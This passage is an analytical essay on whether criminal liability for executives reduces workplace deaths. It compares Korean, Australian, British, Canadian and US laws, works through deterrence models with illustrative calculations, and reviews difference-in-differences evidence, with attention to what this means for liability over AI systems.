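# Does criminal liability for executives make organisations safer? Evidence from workplace deaths and what it means for AI

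## The laws, and what would count as deterrence

When a safety failure at work kills someone, most legal systems let a court fine the company. Several also let prosecutors charge the people who run it and seek prison sentences. South Korea passed the best-known recent law of this type, the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), after a series of industrial disasters. Australia's states and territories have created an offence of industrial manslaughter, and the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States have older laws that can lead to a similar result. Supporters expect such laws to save lives because they think a director who could go to prison will give safety more money and attention than one whose company might pay a fine. Critics expect more paperwork, more lawyers and a search for someone else to blame.

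The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence, because legislators have begun to consider criminal penalties for executives of companies that make and use it. AI has almost no record of such penalties to learn from, and workplace death is the nearest field that does. In both settings, danger tends to build up through many small decisions about staffing, deadlines and testing, and the executive who set the budget is usually not present when the harm happens. But workplace deaths happen at a known place, the victim usually has an identifiable employer, and the deaths are common enough to count every year (828 in Korea in 2021, according to Kang (2022), *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). Harm from an AI system may have none of these properties.

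### Whom the law punishes, and for what degree of fault

Executive liability is the personal criminal liability of a director or senior manager. Corporate liability is the criminal liability of the organisation itself, which courts usually punish with a fine. The two create different incentives because a fine on the company falls mainly on its owners, and the manager who cut the safety budget may have left by the time it is imposed. A director cannot pass a prison term on to anyone else. Some legislatures have tried to make fines equally hard to pass on. Western Australia, Victoria and New South Wales prohibit insurance against safety penalties, though employers may still insure their legal costs, according to *Industrial manslaughter offence in Australia*, a 2024 briefing by the law firm HFW.

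Under older English law, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a "directing mind", a person senior enough to embody the company, was also guilty, according to the *Explanatory Notes* (2007) to Britain's corporate manslaughter statute. Australian courts inherited the same approach. *Industrial manslaughter laws* (Roth, 2024), a briefing for the New South Wales parliament, cites a 2004 committee that found the people who make decisions about workers' safety are rarely senior enough to count as directing minds. Courts could therefore convict small firms, where the owner also runs the shop floor, but seldom big ones. Legislators wrote much of the modern law to get round this rule.

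The laws also differ in how much fault prosecutors must prove. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, and gross negligence falls very far below that standard. Recklessness is knowingly running a serious risk without justification. Under strict liability, prosecutors don't have to prove fault, only that the prohibited thing happened and that the defendant had the required connection to it. Due diligence means the reasonable steps an officer must take to see that the organisation meets its safety duties.

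### The main legal models

| Law | Who can face charges | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* | The chief executive or equivalent; the company | Breach of a duty to manage safety, resulting in a death | Person: prison for one year or more, a fine of up to 1 billion won, or both. Company: fine of up to 5 billion won |
| Australia, industrial manslaughter | The business; its officers | Conduct that causes a death, with a degree of fault that varies by jurisdiction | Person: 20 years to life. Company: fine of roughly A$10–20 million |
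| Australia, officers' due diligence | Officers | Failure to take reasonable steps; no injury needed | 15 years under Commonwealth law for the gravest category; otherwise a fine |
| UK, corporate manslaughter (2007) | Organisations only | A gross breach of a duty of care that causes a death, with senior management playing a substantial part | Unlimited fine |
| UK, section 37 of the 1974 safety act | Directors, managers and similar officers | A safety offence by the company, plus the officer's consent, connivance or neglect | Two years and an unlimited fine |
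| Canada, "Westray" amendments (2004) | Anyone who directs work; organisations | Wanton or reckless disregard for life or safety that causes a death | Person: life. Organisation: unlimited fine |
| US, *Dotterweich* and *Park* | Individuals with authority over the violation | A violation of food and drug law, and the power to prevent or correct it | One year and a fine for a first offence |

Korea's Act grew out of public anger at deaths among contractors' workers. Kang recounts the death of a subcontractor's maintenance worker at a coal-fired power plant and a fire in April 2020 that killed 38 people at a cold-storage warehouse under construction. A similar fire had killed 40 in 2008. The owner and the builder received little or no punishment because the dead were not their own employees.

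The Korean legislature responded by placing safety duties on an organisation's top manager. The law defines the "responsible managing officer" as whoever represents the business and has general authority over it, or whoever takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". It also includes the heads of central government agencies, local governments and designated public institutions. This person must set up and run a safety management system with staff and a budget, act to stop accidents from recurring, ensure that the business obeys official orders to correct hazards, and take the managerial steps needed to comply with other safety statutes. The duties extend to contractors' workers where the business actually controls the site or equipment. The manager commits an offence if a breach of these duties results in a death. Article 6, which creates the offence, mentions neither negligence nor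 recklessness, but Korea's general criminal law requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. On the usual reading, the manager must therefore have known, at least in outline, that the duty was not being met.

Article 6 lets the judge impose at least a year in prison, a fine, or both. Commentators, including Kang, often wrongly describe this as a compulsory year in prison. A Korean judge may also suspend a prison term of up to three years, so everyone given the one-year minimum could avoid prison by keeping to the court's conditions.

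The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees. Smaller businesses, and construction projects worth less than five billion won, had until January 2024, and the provisions on workers' deaths exempt private businesses with fewer than five employees. Trade unions objected to the delay because, as Kang notes, most deaths occur in the smaller firms. The delay was useful to researchers because, for two years, the law covered some businesses but not other, similar ones.

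Australia has two layers of law. The first, which most of the country adopted from 2011, requires every officer of a business to exercise due diligence so that the business meets its safety duties. Comcare, which enforces the Commonwealth (federal) version, lists the required steps in its *Regulatory guide*. Officers must keep their knowledge of safety up to date and understand the hazards of the particular operation. They must see that the business has and uses adequate resources to control risk, gets reports of incidents and hazards to people who act on them, and has working processes for meeting its legal duties. They must also verify that all this is in place. An officer who neglects these steps commits an offence even if nobody gets hurt, and one who negligently or recklessly exposes a person to a risk of death faces up to 15 years in prison.

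Industrial manslaughter is the second layer, and it applies only when someone dies. The Australian Capital Territory has had such an offence in its general criminal code since 2003, but the current series of laws began with Queensland's in 2017. Under the original Queensland text, reproduced in Nicholson (2024), *Review to examine the scope and application of the industrial manslaughter provisions*, prosecutors had to show that a worker died, that a senior officer's act or omission caused the death, and that the officer was negligent about causing it. An act or omission counts as causing the death if it substantially contributes to it. Queensland widened the offence in August 2024 to cover the death of any individual. Forno and McMaster (2024), in *Important amendments to the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 (Qld)*, note that the change also makes clear that several firms in one supply chain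 can be charged.

The other jurisdictions followed with their own wording. New South Wales requires gross negligence and allows 25 years in prison or a A$20 million company fine. Its offence dates from September 2024, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Industrial Manslaughter) Act 2024*. Tasmania, the last state without such a law, passed its bill the same month, according to the law firm Maddocks. Western Australia requires that the defendant knew death or serious harm was likely and disregarded it, while the Northern Territory accepts recklessness or negligence and allows life imprisonment. Trajce Cvetkovski, a business-school academic who worked with the barrister Neville Weston to compare these provisions, told Neilson (2026), in *The problems with Australia’s industrial manslaughter laws*, that the differences leave lawyers unable to advise national companies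 with confidence. The Queensland Act defines a corporation's "senior officer" broadly, as anyone who takes part in management, with or without the title of director, contrary to Cvetkovski's complaint that no related statute explains who counts as one.

Australian opponents of industrial manslaughter laws made an argument that is also relevant to drafting a law for AI. As Roth summarises it, the existing safety offences punish exposure to risk, so an inspector can act before anybody dies, whereas the new offence depends on an outcome that is partly luck. If two managers ignore the same brake fault, only the one whose truck kills someone commits manslaughter. Supporters reply that the risk offences had produced few serious penalties, and that families and the public expect a death to have graver consequences. Both sides can be right, and Australia has in effect accepted both arguments by keeping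 the risk offences alongside the new one.

Under Britain's 2007 Act, prosecutions are of organisations and not of individuals, according to *About corporate manslaughter* by HSE, the safety regulator. The CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales states that an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management's part must be a substantial element of the breach, but no single manager has to be guilty of anything, so prosecutors no longer have to identify a directing mind.

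British directors can be charged under other laws. Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes a director or manager guilty alongside the company when the company commits a safety offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. The offence requires neither a death nor a gross failure, and the maximum sentence is correspondingly low, at two years in prison. A director whose own gross negligence kills someone can also be charged with common-law manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Evidence on the 2007 Act cannot show how the threat of prison affects executives, because the Act contains no such threat.

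Canada's Westray amendments are named after a coal mine in Nova Scotia where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992. The prosecution of two managers later collapsed. Parliament's changes to the Criminal Code took effect in March 2004. Under section 217.1, everyone who directs another person's work, or has the authority to do so, has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm. Breaching that duty is criminal negligence if it shows wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives or safety. The duty applies to site foremen as well as chief executives, and the evidence relates much more directly to the foreman. An organisation is guilty if its representatives' conduct, individually or together, amounts to negligence and a responsible senior officer departed markedly from the care needed to prevent it.

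The American doctrine, which comes from food and drug law rather than workplace safety, goes furthest towards liability without fault. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought medicines from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew of the defects. The Court held that it was enough that he had a "responsible share" in the transaction.

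*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the idea to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Park assigned the matter to subordinates, but a second inspection found rodents again. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors make their case by showing that an executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and did not do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. Lawyers still argue about whether this is strict liability or a demanding form of negligence, since Park had received a warning. The US federal workplace safety statute is narrower. An employer whose wilful violation kills an employee faces at most six months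 in prison for a first offence.

### Developers, integrators and deployers

Applying any of these legal models to AI requires distinguishing between the developer, the integrator and the deployer. Suppose a supermarket runs a driverless forklift in its warehouse. The developer is the company that trained the vision model the forklift uses to recognise people. The integrator is the manufacturer that built the model into the forklift. The deployer is the supermarket, which uses the forklift around its staff. If the forklift crushes someone, the fault may lie in the model, in how the manufacturer fitted it, or in the supermarket's decision to let people walk in the same aisles. One company can hold more than one role, as when a developer uses its own model in its offices.

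Workplace law already applies to the deployer in this example, because a business must keep its staff safe from a dangerous forklift whatever steers it. In New South Wales, the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* adds a duty to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that a business's use of algorithms, AI, automation or online platforms does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It also requires businesses to consider whether software that allocates work creates unreasonable workloads or surveillance. The bill became law in February 2026, according to the law firm Ashurst, and takes effect on a date to be set by proclamation.

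The amendment does not mention executives, but existing law already covers them. Officers must exercise due diligence over every safety duty of the business, including new ones, and the state's manslaughter offence covers grossly negligent breaches of those duties. Once the new duty is in force, a director of a business that deploys an AI system could face up to 25 years in prison if grossly negligent use of the system led to a death.

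It is less clear how the law applies to developers. Korea's Act has a separate chapter that imposes the same penalties when a defective product kills a member of the public, but the Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property. A delivery robot fits that definition, but a model that customers use over the internet may not.

### What the evidence has to show

Deterrence can be general or specific. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened penalty on people who have not received one, and it is the main benefit expected of executive liability. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the organisation that received it. Evidence for one does not establish the other, because a firm may improve after an inspection while its competitors do not change.

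The most important outcome is the number of deaths and serious injuries relative to the number of people at work. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a release from Australia's union federation, reports that 222 workers died of traumatic injuries in 2025, the most since 2012. Every Australian jurisdiction had passed an industrial manslaughter law by then. The total does not show that these laws failed, because the workforce has grown and we don't know how many workers would have died without them. Similarly, if Korea's rate of fatal accidents fell further after the Act took effect, that could be an earlier trend continuing. By Kang's figures, the rate had already fallen from 7.86 per 100,000 workers in 2011 to 4.31 in 2021.

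Deaths are rare in any one company, so researchers also look at what companies do. But it is hard to tell real safety measures from records of them. A machine guard, an extra person on a night shift or a supervisor's power to stop the line directly reduces the danger, while a manual or a signed checklist may not. The kind of "safety and health management system" that Korea requires can be a real measure or just paperwork, and so can most of the processes on Comcare's list. Spending figures have the same problem, because a safety budget may pay for scaffolding or for legal advice.

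Blame shifting means changing who will be held responsible without reducing the danger. A company might appoint a safety chief in the hope that prosecutors will charge that person instead of the chief executive, and the second half of Korea's definition of a responsible managing officer gives it some reason to try. It might also hand its most dangerous work to a contractor. Outsourcing can distort the other measurements, because deaths move from the large company's figures to those of a small firm that no researcher is following. A study that counts deaths only among a company's own employees could then show an improvement in safety where there was none.

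Convictions are the most visible product of these laws, but they are poor evidence of deterrence. A conviction establishes that a court traced a death to a defendant's failure, not how many other deaths the law prevented. Suppose a country has 100 workplace deaths a year and four convicted executives. The law may have reduced deaths from 125 or changed nothing, and there would be four convictions in either case. An increase in convictions is just as ambiguous, since it could come from bolder prosecutors or more dangerous workplaces.

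A shortage of convictions proves little by itself either. Cvetkovski told Neilson that the individuals prosecuted for industrial manslaughter in Queensland could be counted "on one finger", none of them a senior figure in a large company, and concluded that the law is not working. This is a strong complaint about accountability but weaker evidence on deterrence, because a law that frightened every executive into taking care would also produce few cases. Australia has many workplace deaths to investigate, so deterrence is unlikely to be the full explanation, but many of those deaths would not support a manslaughter charge under any enforcement policy. Roth reports that road and rail drivers were the largest group among the dead in New South Wales between 2018 and 2022.

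Answering the question requires a comparison with what would have happened without the law. Australian ministers had no such comparison when they debated the offence. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, advised them in 2019 that no submission had given sufficient evidence that an industrial manslaughter offence would reduce deaths or that the existing offences were inadequate, but most of the country legislated anyway.

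## What theory predicts when executives face prison

The economic theory of deterrence treats breaking the law as a gamble. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it, after allowing for the chance and size of the punishment, than from using the same time and money another way. The offender doesn't have to want to hurt anyone. A manager who puts off repairing a crane is certain to save money but accepts a small chance of a death, a prosecution and a penalty.

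Applied to that manager, Becker's rule is that a penalty deters when the expected loss it adds exceeds the cost of care. In symbols, a safety measure is worth taking when

*d* × *c* × *L* > *K*

Here *d* is how much the measure lowers the yearly chance of a death, *c* is the chance that a death leads to a conviction, *L* is the loss from a conviction, and *K* is the yearly cost of the measure. Accidents also stop production and lead to compensation claims, so *K* should be the cost minus what the company would save on those.

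### An illustrative calculation

At the national rate that Kang reported for 2021, 4.31 deaths per 100,000 workers, a hypothetical Korean manufacturer with about 460 workers would have a 2% chance of a death in any year. A safety measure costing 500 million won a year would cut that chance to 1%. In this example, 30% of deaths lead to a conviction, the fine averages 98 million won, and 3.5% of convicted managers go to prison. The rest receive fines or suspended sentences. All these figures are illustrative.

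The measure lowers the yearly chance of a conviction by 0.3 percentage points (1% × 30%). At the average fine, that saves an expected 294,000 won a year, about 1/1,700 of what the measure costs. The manager's yearly risk of prison falls by 0.3% × 3.5%, or about 1 in 9,500.

This measure costs 50 billion won for each death it prevents, and a government might reasonably decline to pay that much. A measure that achieved the same reduction for 10 million won a year would prevent deaths at 1 billion won each. Almost anyone would want that measure, but it would still cost 34 times as much as it saved in expected fines.

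The table changes one assumption at a time, and then all of them together.

| Assumption changed | Expected fines saved per year | Cut in the manager's yearly risk of prison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294,000 won | 1 in 9,500 |
| Every death leads to a conviction | 980,000 won | 1 in 2,900 |
| Every fine is the legal maximum for a company, 5 billion won | 15 million won | 1 in 9,500 |
| Every convicted manager goes to prison | 294,000 won | 1 in 330 |
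| The measure cuts the risk of a death from 20% to 10% | 2.9 million won | 1 in 950 |
| All four | 500 million won | 1 in 10 |

Because the terms are multiplied together, doubling any one of them has the same effect, but some can rise further than others. The conviction rate can little more than triple, whereas the fine could grow fifty-fold before reaching the legal maximum, so the size of the fine matters most to the company. Even so, fines cover the cost of the measure only if every death leads to a conviction, every fine is the legal maximum and the measure cuts the risk of a death from 20% to 10%. A 20% risk would also require a workforce of about 5,000, and the measure would probably cost more for a workforce of that size.

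The table leaves out the most important assumption for the manager, which is how much of the 500 million won he or she bears personally. The money belongs to the shareholders, and the manager loses only part of a bonus or some of the board's goodwill. Suppose the bonus is 0.1% of profit, so that approving the measure costs the manager 500,000 won. Becker values a prison term as lost earnings plus the worth of the lost freedom, which makes prison a larger loss for high earners. For a manager who would give up 5 billion won to avoid prison, cutting the risk by 1 in 9,500 is worth about 525,000 won, just enough to justify approval. If the bonus is 1% of profit, approval costs 5 million won, and the threat of prison is far too small to justify it. The threat can therefore persuade a manager to approve the measure when the fine would not persuade the company, but the result depends heavily on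 how the company pays its managers.

### Stigma, trial and loss of office

After a death, an executive is less likely to be imprisoned than to be investigated or convicted. Becker noted that his formula could also include the costs of arrests and trials that end without a conviction. Suppose that investigators question the chief executive after every death, and that the lawyers, lost time and bad publicity are as unwelcome as losing 500 million won. The safety measure lowers the annual chance of such an investigation by one percentage point, which is worth 5 million won to the executive, almost ten times the value of the lower risk of prison. If a convicted executive would also lose a job worth 2 billion won, the lower risk of conviction is worth another 6 million won. The sums are guesses, but under these assumptions an investigation is about 95 times as likely as prison, so it could easily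 be the larger deterrent. Some of this effect would exist without executive liability, since prosecuting a company also brings investigators and reporters to its head office.

Stigma may not deter well when convictions are rare. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that law can deter by expressing society's condemnation as well as by imposing formal penalties, but that both require governments to reliably catch and punish most offenders. If only a few executives are convicted after similar deaths, their colleagues may see the convictions as bad luck.

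Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to an increase in the punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, while people who like risk do the reverse. An executive who is cautious about personal freedom might therefore fear an unlikely prison term more than the expected penalty would suggest. But Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite evidence that a high chance of a small penalty deters people more than a low chance of a large one when the expected penalty is the same. On that evidence, a 1 in 9,500 risk of prison would be a poor deterrent even if the punishment were severe.

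### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why punishing managers may help even when a company has to pay for all the harm it causes. The company's owners would already want its managers to take proper care, but their ways of enforcing it are limited. They can dismiss a careless employee or sue for damages, but dismissal does little to deter someone who can find another job, and few people own enough to pay for a serious accident. The state can impose heavier penalties than an employer can.

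In their example, an employee's carelessness could cause $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and lowers the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $15,000. The company must pay for any harm, so it wants the employee to take care. But the most it can do after an accident is withhold a year's wages, about $32,300. The employee can therefore expect to end up with $30,000 after paying for care, or $31,030 without taking care, and so chooses to be careless.

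Now suppose the state can collect a $100,000 fine from an employee, which the company could not have obtained itself. The company has to raise the wage by about $1,000 to make up for the risk of being fined. A careful employee then expects to net $30,000, and a careless one only $28,000. The company also gains, because its expected cost per employee, including liability for accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000 or less.

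Polinsky and Shavell's argument also supports prison when an employee has too few assets for even the state's fine to deter them, provided that imprisonment doesn't cost society too much. They would punish employees only for negligence but make the company pay for every accident. Employees who met the legal standard would not be punished, and if courts made no mistakes, the threat of prison could deter negligence without anyone being locked up.

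Another reason to punish executives personally is that a company can't pay a fine larger than its assets. A fine of 50 million won would bankrupt a small contractor with 50 million won in assets, so raising the fine to 5 billion would not deter it further, but the threat of prison could still deter its owner. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat prison for environmental damage as a second-best option when legal caps or an individual's limited assets keep fines too low.

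In large companies the bigger problem is that managers and shareholders want different things. Arlen and Kraakman observe that managers of listed companies bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. Buell (2017) argues in *Criminally Bad Management* that managers are attractive targets for the law because they have power over other employees, and that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effect on them. Insurance strengthens the case for prison because prison is the one penalty that nobody else can bear for the manager.

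The argument for adding executive liability is weaker where fines on companies are still too low. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company already pays for the full harm. If it sometimes escapes liability, they would set its penalty at the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. In the Korean illustration, the expected fine for each death is 29 million won (30% of 98 million). If society put the harm from a death at 2 billion won, their formula would give a penalty of about 6.7 billion, including any compensation paid to the family. That suggests raising company fines first, at least for companies that can pay them, and using prison for what fines cannot do. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 2012) concludes that the best deterrence generally requires both individual and corporate criminal liability.

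### Concealment

Managers may be able to reduce their risk of punishment by keeping information from prosecutors, whereas the argument so far assumes they do it by preventing harm. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, developed this objection for companies. Arlen and Kraakman give a simple version, in which five of a company's employees will commit an offence if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one offence in five. With monitoring, only three commit the offence, but the authorities detect half of the cases because monitoring produces evidence. If each detected offence costs the company a fine of *F*, its expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F* without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F* with it. Monitoring prevents two offences but raises the company's expected fines by half, and a larger *F* makes monitoring still less attractive.

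Their model covers deliberate offences, for which companies are liable whatever precautions they took, so applying it to executives and accidents takes some care. A workplace death is much harder to hide than a fraud, but an executive can more easily hide evidence of having known about the danger, or avoid collecting it. Suppose the manufacturer introduces a system for reporting near misses, which halves the yearly chance of a death from 2% to 1%. The system also creates a file of warnings addressed to the chief executive, which raises the chance of a conviction after a death from 30% to 70%. The executive's yearly risk of conviction then rises from 0.6% to 0.7%, even though a death is half as likely.

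How serious this problem is depends on the wording of the law. Korea's Act is usually read as requiring some knowledge of the breach, so ignorance may protect a manager there. Under Australia's due diligence rules, ignorance is itself a breach.

Arlen and Kraakman propose reducing the penalty for companies that monitor properly. If the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, and companies that monitor do not have to pay it, monitoring is cheaper. But the discount has to be large. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that American discounts for detecting and reporting crimes were too small, especially for large companies whose managers were involved. Executive liability makes reporting harder to encourage, because the person deciding whether to report may be the one facing prison, and a discount on the company's fine gives that person little reason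 to do so.

### Effort directed at the court

Discounts and due diligence defences both require a court to recognise good precautions, and some precautions are much easier to prove than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the equivalent problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

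In the simplest form of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. Any bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it pay more than an hour on the other, so the worker abandons the unmeasured task. Without a bonus, the worker still does some work willingly and will divide it as the employer asks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is therefore a flat wage.

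Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument has a close parallel in workplace safety, although they were not writing about courts. After a death, a court can read risk assessments, training records and board minutes, but it will find it harder to establish whether supervisors listened when a worker said that the scaffold was moving. A manager who fears conviction therefore has reason to put more effort into keeping records and perhaps less into making the scaffold safe.

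A death, however, is itself an indicator of real safety, though a rare and unreliable one, so a manager can cut the risk of conviction either by preventing deaths or by preparing a better defence. In the illustration, the 500 million won safety measure cuts the yearly risk of conviction from 0.6% to 0.3%. Suppose lawyers could compile a file for 50 million won that halved the chance of conviction after a death, from 30% to 15%. The manager's risk would also fall to 0.3%, at a tenth of the price, but the file would prevent no deaths. It would not prevent the investigation after a death either, so a manager who fears the investigation more than the verdict has a stronger reason to pay for the safety measure.

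Paperwork and safety can also go together, as when an inspection gets a broken machine guard repaired and leaves a record. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when doing one task makes the other easier. Their result favours legal duties that are hard to document without carrying them out. *Deterring Corporate Crime* warns against exempting companies from liability merely for adopting a compliance programme that appears effective.

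### Delegation, caution and pay

An executive who cannot easily reduce a danger may be able to hand responsibility for it to someone else. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to make one person responsible for each task, and a safety director who controls a budget and can stop production may do the job better than a busy chief executive. Appointing a safety director without those powers may give the chief executive a legal defence but does little to protect workers. Polinsky and Shavell point out that employees in a team may expect to escape punishment because nobody can establish who was to blame, so the threat deters all of them less.

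Korea's rules on contractors create a related incentive. A business can escape its duties to a contractor's workers by giving up control of the site and equipment. If the contractor knows less about the hazards than the business does, the site becomes more dangerous.

In theory, criminal liability can also deter too much. Polinsky and Shavell note that when courts sometimes convict careful people, employees may take precautions that cost more than they are worth, or avoid useful activities. Engert and Goldluecke similarly find that courts should not hold company managers liable when the evidence of whether they took care is very unreliable, because even careful managers would face too much risk. This supports a gross negligence standard, as in New South Wales, over one of ordinary negligence. Excessive deterrence fits less easily with the calculation above, because a threat too remote to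 make ordinary care worthwhile should not cause excessive care either, unless executives overestimate the risk or care greatly about stigma. Critics who say these laws both fail to deter and make executives too cautious need one of those explanations.

Finally, executives can ask for higher pay. At the illustrative prison risk of about 1 in 4,800 a year without the measure, someone who valued avoiding prison at 5 billion won would want roughly 1 million won extra a year. That is trivial for a chief executive, although stigma and the risk of investigation would add to it. A higher salary doesn't cancel the deterrent, because the executive receives it whether or not anyone dies and still loses by being convicted. Reimbursing a fine afterwards does weaken the deterrent. Higher pay could also change who takes the job, since people who worry least about prison will accept the smallest increase.

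### What each account predicts

| Account | Deaths and injuries | Inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Both fall in companies the law covers, compared with similar ones it does not | More equipment, more safety staff, more stoppages of unsafe work |
| Penalty too small | No change from the earlier trend | Little change, or a burst of activity that fades once sentences prove light |
| Concealment | Reported injuries fall but deaths do not | Fewer written warnings, audits and near-miss reports |
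| Effort directed at courts | Little change | Spending on lawyers, consultants and manuals grows faster than spending on equipment |
| Delegation | Deaths move from large companies to contractors | New safety directors who lack control of budgets |
| Excessive caution | Deaths fall, partly because dangerous work stops or moves elsewhere | Cancelled projects and lost output |
| Higher pay | No distinct effect | Higher pay, or more refusals, for posts that carry liability |

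Several of these effects could occur in the same company, and some are hard to tell apart in the data. A drop in reported near misses may mean that fewer happened, or that workers have learned not to report them. Deaths are a better measure because they are hard to hide.

Deterrence theory also predicts that the largest companies will respond most strongly, because their heads are far more likely to face an investigation and spend the company's money rather than their own to avoid one. At Korea's 2021 rate of workplace deaths, a company with 10,000 workers has about a 35% chance of at least one death in a year, compared with about 0.4% for a company with 100 workers. The largest companies also have the most contractors and the most managers to whom a chief executive can pass responsibility, so a test of this prediction must include deaths among their contractors' workers.

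## Deaths and injuries after the laws took effect

South Korea is the best place to check whether deaths fell faster where executives faced prosecution, because the Serious Accidents Punishment Act exempted smaller businesses and smaller construction projects for its first two years. Australian states can also be compared, since they adopted industrial manslaughter laws in different years, but they have far fewer deaths to compare. Britain and Canada each changed the law for the whole country at once, so neither allows this kind of comparison.

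### Korea's covered and uncovered businesses

The natural way to estimate a law's effect on deaths is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the law covers with the change in a group it doesn't. Suppose that after a law takes effect, the yearly death rate falls from 4 to 3 per 100,000 workers in covered businesses and from 6 to 5.5 in uncovered ones. The fall in uncovered businesses shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the law's estimated effect is the extra fall of 0.5 in covered businesses. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is only right if their rates would have changed by the same amount without the law. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually check whether the groups' rates moved together in earlier years.

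Park, Woo and Lee, writing in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* in 2026, applied this method to national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023, broken down by business size and industry. Over the whole period, injuries and diseases increased and deaths declined slightly. The researchers found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths after the Act took effect. Rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction, which they interpreted as an early sign of better prevention in a dangerous industry.

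The disease result is weak evidence for the law. Hearing loss and dust diseases of the lung take years to develop, so precautions that began in 2022 would hardly have affected the number of recorded cases by the end of 2023. A change in how many workers claimed compensation, or in which claims the authorities accepted, could affect that number much sooner. The result could also be due to chance. The p-value was below 0.015, meaning that a result this strong would occur less than 1.5% of the time if the law had no effect. But researchers who test three outcomes in each of five industries have about a 20% chance of finding at least one such result even if the law has no effect anywhere.

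The finding on deaths also needs care, because a study can miss an effect that exists. Deaths vary from year to year even when the danger stays the same, typically by about the square root of their number, so a group that averages 250 deaths a year will often record 235 or 265. Suppose that covered businesses have 250 deaths a year and uncovered ones 400, and that researchers compare five years before the law with two years after it. Chance alone could produce an apparent relative fall of up to about 12%. If the law prevented one in ten deaths at covered businesses, or 25 a year, a study of this size would usually find no significant effect, though it would have a good chance of detecting a fall of a quarter. Park and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to doubt that the Act brought a large and immediate improvement, but it provides little evidence about whether there was a modest one.

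The Korean figures could also hide an effect of the Act. Parliament passed it a year before it took effect, so companies had all of 2021 to prepare. The labour ministry also ran extra inspections that year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Accident Deaths 1000→500"… Government Fails to Reduce Even by 200*. Any lives this preparation saved in 2021 would make the "before" period look safer and the later improvement smaller.

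Uncovered businesses knew that the law would apply to them from January 2024. Many also worked as contractors for large companies that had a new reason to check on them. If these businesses became safer too, the method subtracts their improvement from its estimate of the law's effect. Contractors' workers may also be counted in the wrong group. The Act makes a company responsible for them on sites it controls, but in statistics sorted by employer size, their deaths could be counted under a small, uncovered contractor.

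Other biases would make the law look more effective than it was, such as outsourcing that moves deaths from the covered group to the uncovered one. The two groups may also have been on different trends before the law. The union federation 민주노총, in its *중대재해처벌법 50인(억)미만 사업장 적용유예 연장 반대 의견서* (2023), which opposes further delay for small workplaces, calculates that workplaces with fewer than 50 employees had 76% of fatal accident victims between 2013 and 2022, but 80% from 2020 to 2022. Two of those last three years came before the Act took effect, so larger workplaces may already have been improving faster, or employing a smaller share of workers.

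Comparing absolute changes in death rates can be misleading. Suppose every business's death rate fell by a tenth for reasons unrelated to the law. In the example above, the rate would fall from 4 to 3.6 in covered businesses and from 6 to 5.4 in uncovered ones. Because the fall is larger in uncovered businesses, a study that compared absolute changes would wrongly conclude that the law had increased deaths.

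Korea also began to cut the maximum working week from 68 hours to 52 in 2018, during the study period. Using difference-in-differences, 류 and 송 (2022) found in *법정 최대 근로가능시간 단축이 산업재해에 미친 영향* that the cap shortened the week by about two hours at companies with 300 or more employees where people had averaged at least 40 hours, but had no significant effect on deaths or on injuries that needed treatment. The cap is therefore unlikely to have distorted the later comparison much. The pandemic is harder to rule out. Kim (2024) reported in *Fewer workers die at industrial sites, but government doubts on Serious Accidents Punishment Act* that Kang Tae-sun, a professor of safety management, argued that the Act had protected workers, because employment recovered after the pandemic without a matching rise in deaths. A difference-in-differences study would capture that protection only if the recovery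 had been similar in small and large businesses.

### What the Korean death counts show

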